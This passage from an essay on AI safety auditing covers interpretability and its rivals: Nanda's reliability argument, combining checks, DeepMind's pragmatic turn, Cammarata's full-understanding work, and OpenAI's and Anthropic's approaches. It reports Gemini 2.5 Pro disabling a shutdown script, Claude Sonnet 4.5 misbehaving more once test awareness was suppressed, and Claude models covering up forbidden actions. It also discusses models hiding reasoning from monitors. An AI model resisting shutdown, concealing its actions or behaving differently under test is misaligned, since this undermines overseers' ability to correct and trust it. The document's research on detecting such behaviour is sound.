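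Nanda tentatively defines "high reliability" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. To demonstrate a detection rate that high with model organisms, auditors would need 2,995 consecutive catches, as shown in the last row of the earlier table. But behavioural testers would need just as many, which is roughly Nanda's point.

He concludes that developers should combine imperfect methods. Besides interpretability, he lists having another model read a model's written reasoning, editing that reasoning, asking many copies of the model the same question and looking for inconsistencies, and staging opportunities for the model to misbehave.

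Combining methods helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two checks each have a 70% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Passing one lowers a 10% chance of misalignment to 3.4%. If their errors are independent, passing both lowers it to 1.1%, about as good as a single audit with a 90% detection rate. If both checks always err on the same models, the second adds nothing. Real checks will be somewhere in between, and developers would have to run several on the same model organisms to find out where.

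Rob Wiblin, summarizing a 2025 interview with Nanda, gives a rougher target. Picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps. On one reading, an audit always misses the same 10% of concepts, so a plan that depends on one of them would go unnoticed however often it recurred. If the misses are random, a plan that recurs even a few times will almost certainly be noticed.

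One reader of Nanda's argument pointed out that developers may want to convince other people that a model is deceptive, and doubted that evidence from its internals would do this. Another thought auditors could aim for less than a complete list of features. If each generation of models helps to build the next, it may be enough to know whether deception is rising or falling between generations. That is easier to determine, but a fall in detected deception would be reassuring only if the audit's detection rate hadn't fallen too.

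### Would understanding 99.9% of a model be enough?

Nanda also asked whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling out a deception circuit. A reader replied that 99.9% would be plenty, because developers could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception circuit in it. The reader added that this reduced version could do useful research or act as a trusted overseer for the original.

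This is a clever answer because the auditor doesn't need to know what is in the remainder, only that the model works well enough without it.

One objection was that this is still far off. Another reader said that existing explanations account for about 20–50% of the very small parts of models that they address. Replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions is a crude attempt at the same thing, and doing this for even a single layer of GPT-4 reduced its performance about as much as cutting its training compute by 90% would.

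The other objection was that someone can run a reconstruction without understanding it. A reconstruction contains the exact strength of every latent, and those numbers could carry information missing from the labels. The latents may also not mean quite what people think. Even with a stricter definition of understanding, the last few percent might consist of many small rules that each make sense but do something unexpected together. This reader put the chance that a superintelligence could hide something from such a check at more than 0.1%, but mainly doubted whether anyone could reach 99.9%.

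I find the proposal more convincing as a goal than the replies suggest. It would change the question from whether auditors had missed anything to whether they understood what they kept, which they could work on piece by piece. But it doesn't help an auditor who has to decide about a model this year.

### Google DeepMind's turn and its critics

Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has reorganised its work along these lines. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They were disappointed by the progress that they and others had made towards that goal. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour they now cared about, that of large models acting as agents over long chains of reasoning.

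The team now starts with a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal. One example is finding the hidden aim of a model organism. The team tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine the model's internals.

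Their main example of useful internal work is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to about 8% after researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested. SAEs did no better at this than a simple steering direction.

The team thinks it spent too long in 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction error without knowing what level would be good enough for any purpose. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

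One critic of the announcement argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would be useful. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science, but thinks too many already prefer it.

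*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that research on a model's internals requires extra resources, yet the pragmatic approach judges it against behavioural methods that don't. Projects therefore survive if they beat a benchmark, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The critique's example is natural language autoencoders, which can describe thoughts the model never had and don't show which part of an activation led to a given description.

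After a clean audit, a developer deciding whether to release a model can use the method's measured detection rate even if nobody understands why the method works. But without that understanding, it is difficult to argue that the rate will be similar for a fault unlike any in the test.

### The case for full understanding

Some researchers still aim to understand whole networks. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on GPT-4's dictionary, has defended that goal. Cammarata is the most optimistic. According to *I Can See Everything*, he compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which understanding one piece limits what its neighbours can be. If he is right, understanding the whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many finer parts.

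His results have improved quickly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Some of the apparent improvement may come from changes in method or in what counts as an interpretable neuron. *I Can See Everything* gives a similar warning about comparing the 1.7% with his 90% for Qwen3-32B. It also names Gao among the researchers who responded coolly.

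Nanda objects that knowing what each neuron does may not reveal what they do together. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks together form part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could check even the pairs by hand. Cammarata could reply that such a plan would have to affect many other neurons, which would look odd once most of the network was understood. That seems plausible if the plan is elaborate, but less plausible if it is brief.

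### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every situation it might encounter. It describes three approaches the company invests in, none of which is a feature audit: fixed tests for known faults, observation during training and deployment, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI thinks the three together provide stronger evidence than any one alone, which is close to Nanda's position.

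It found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore be useful for comparing models even when the rate it measures differs from the rate in real use, and the same may be true of feature audits.

OpenAI has also shown interest in the more ambitious research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

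Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives two reasons. First, Claude and other models have misbehaved seriously, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Second, models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

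This also affects Nanda's portfolio. In 2025 he thought monitoring a model's written reasoning was easier than interpretability and probably a better first choice for early powerful systems. One reader warned then that monitoring might not work on the models people would most want to control, because those models could reason in a form that nobody can read. If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, developers will have to rely more on internal methods, even if those methods haven't become more accurate.
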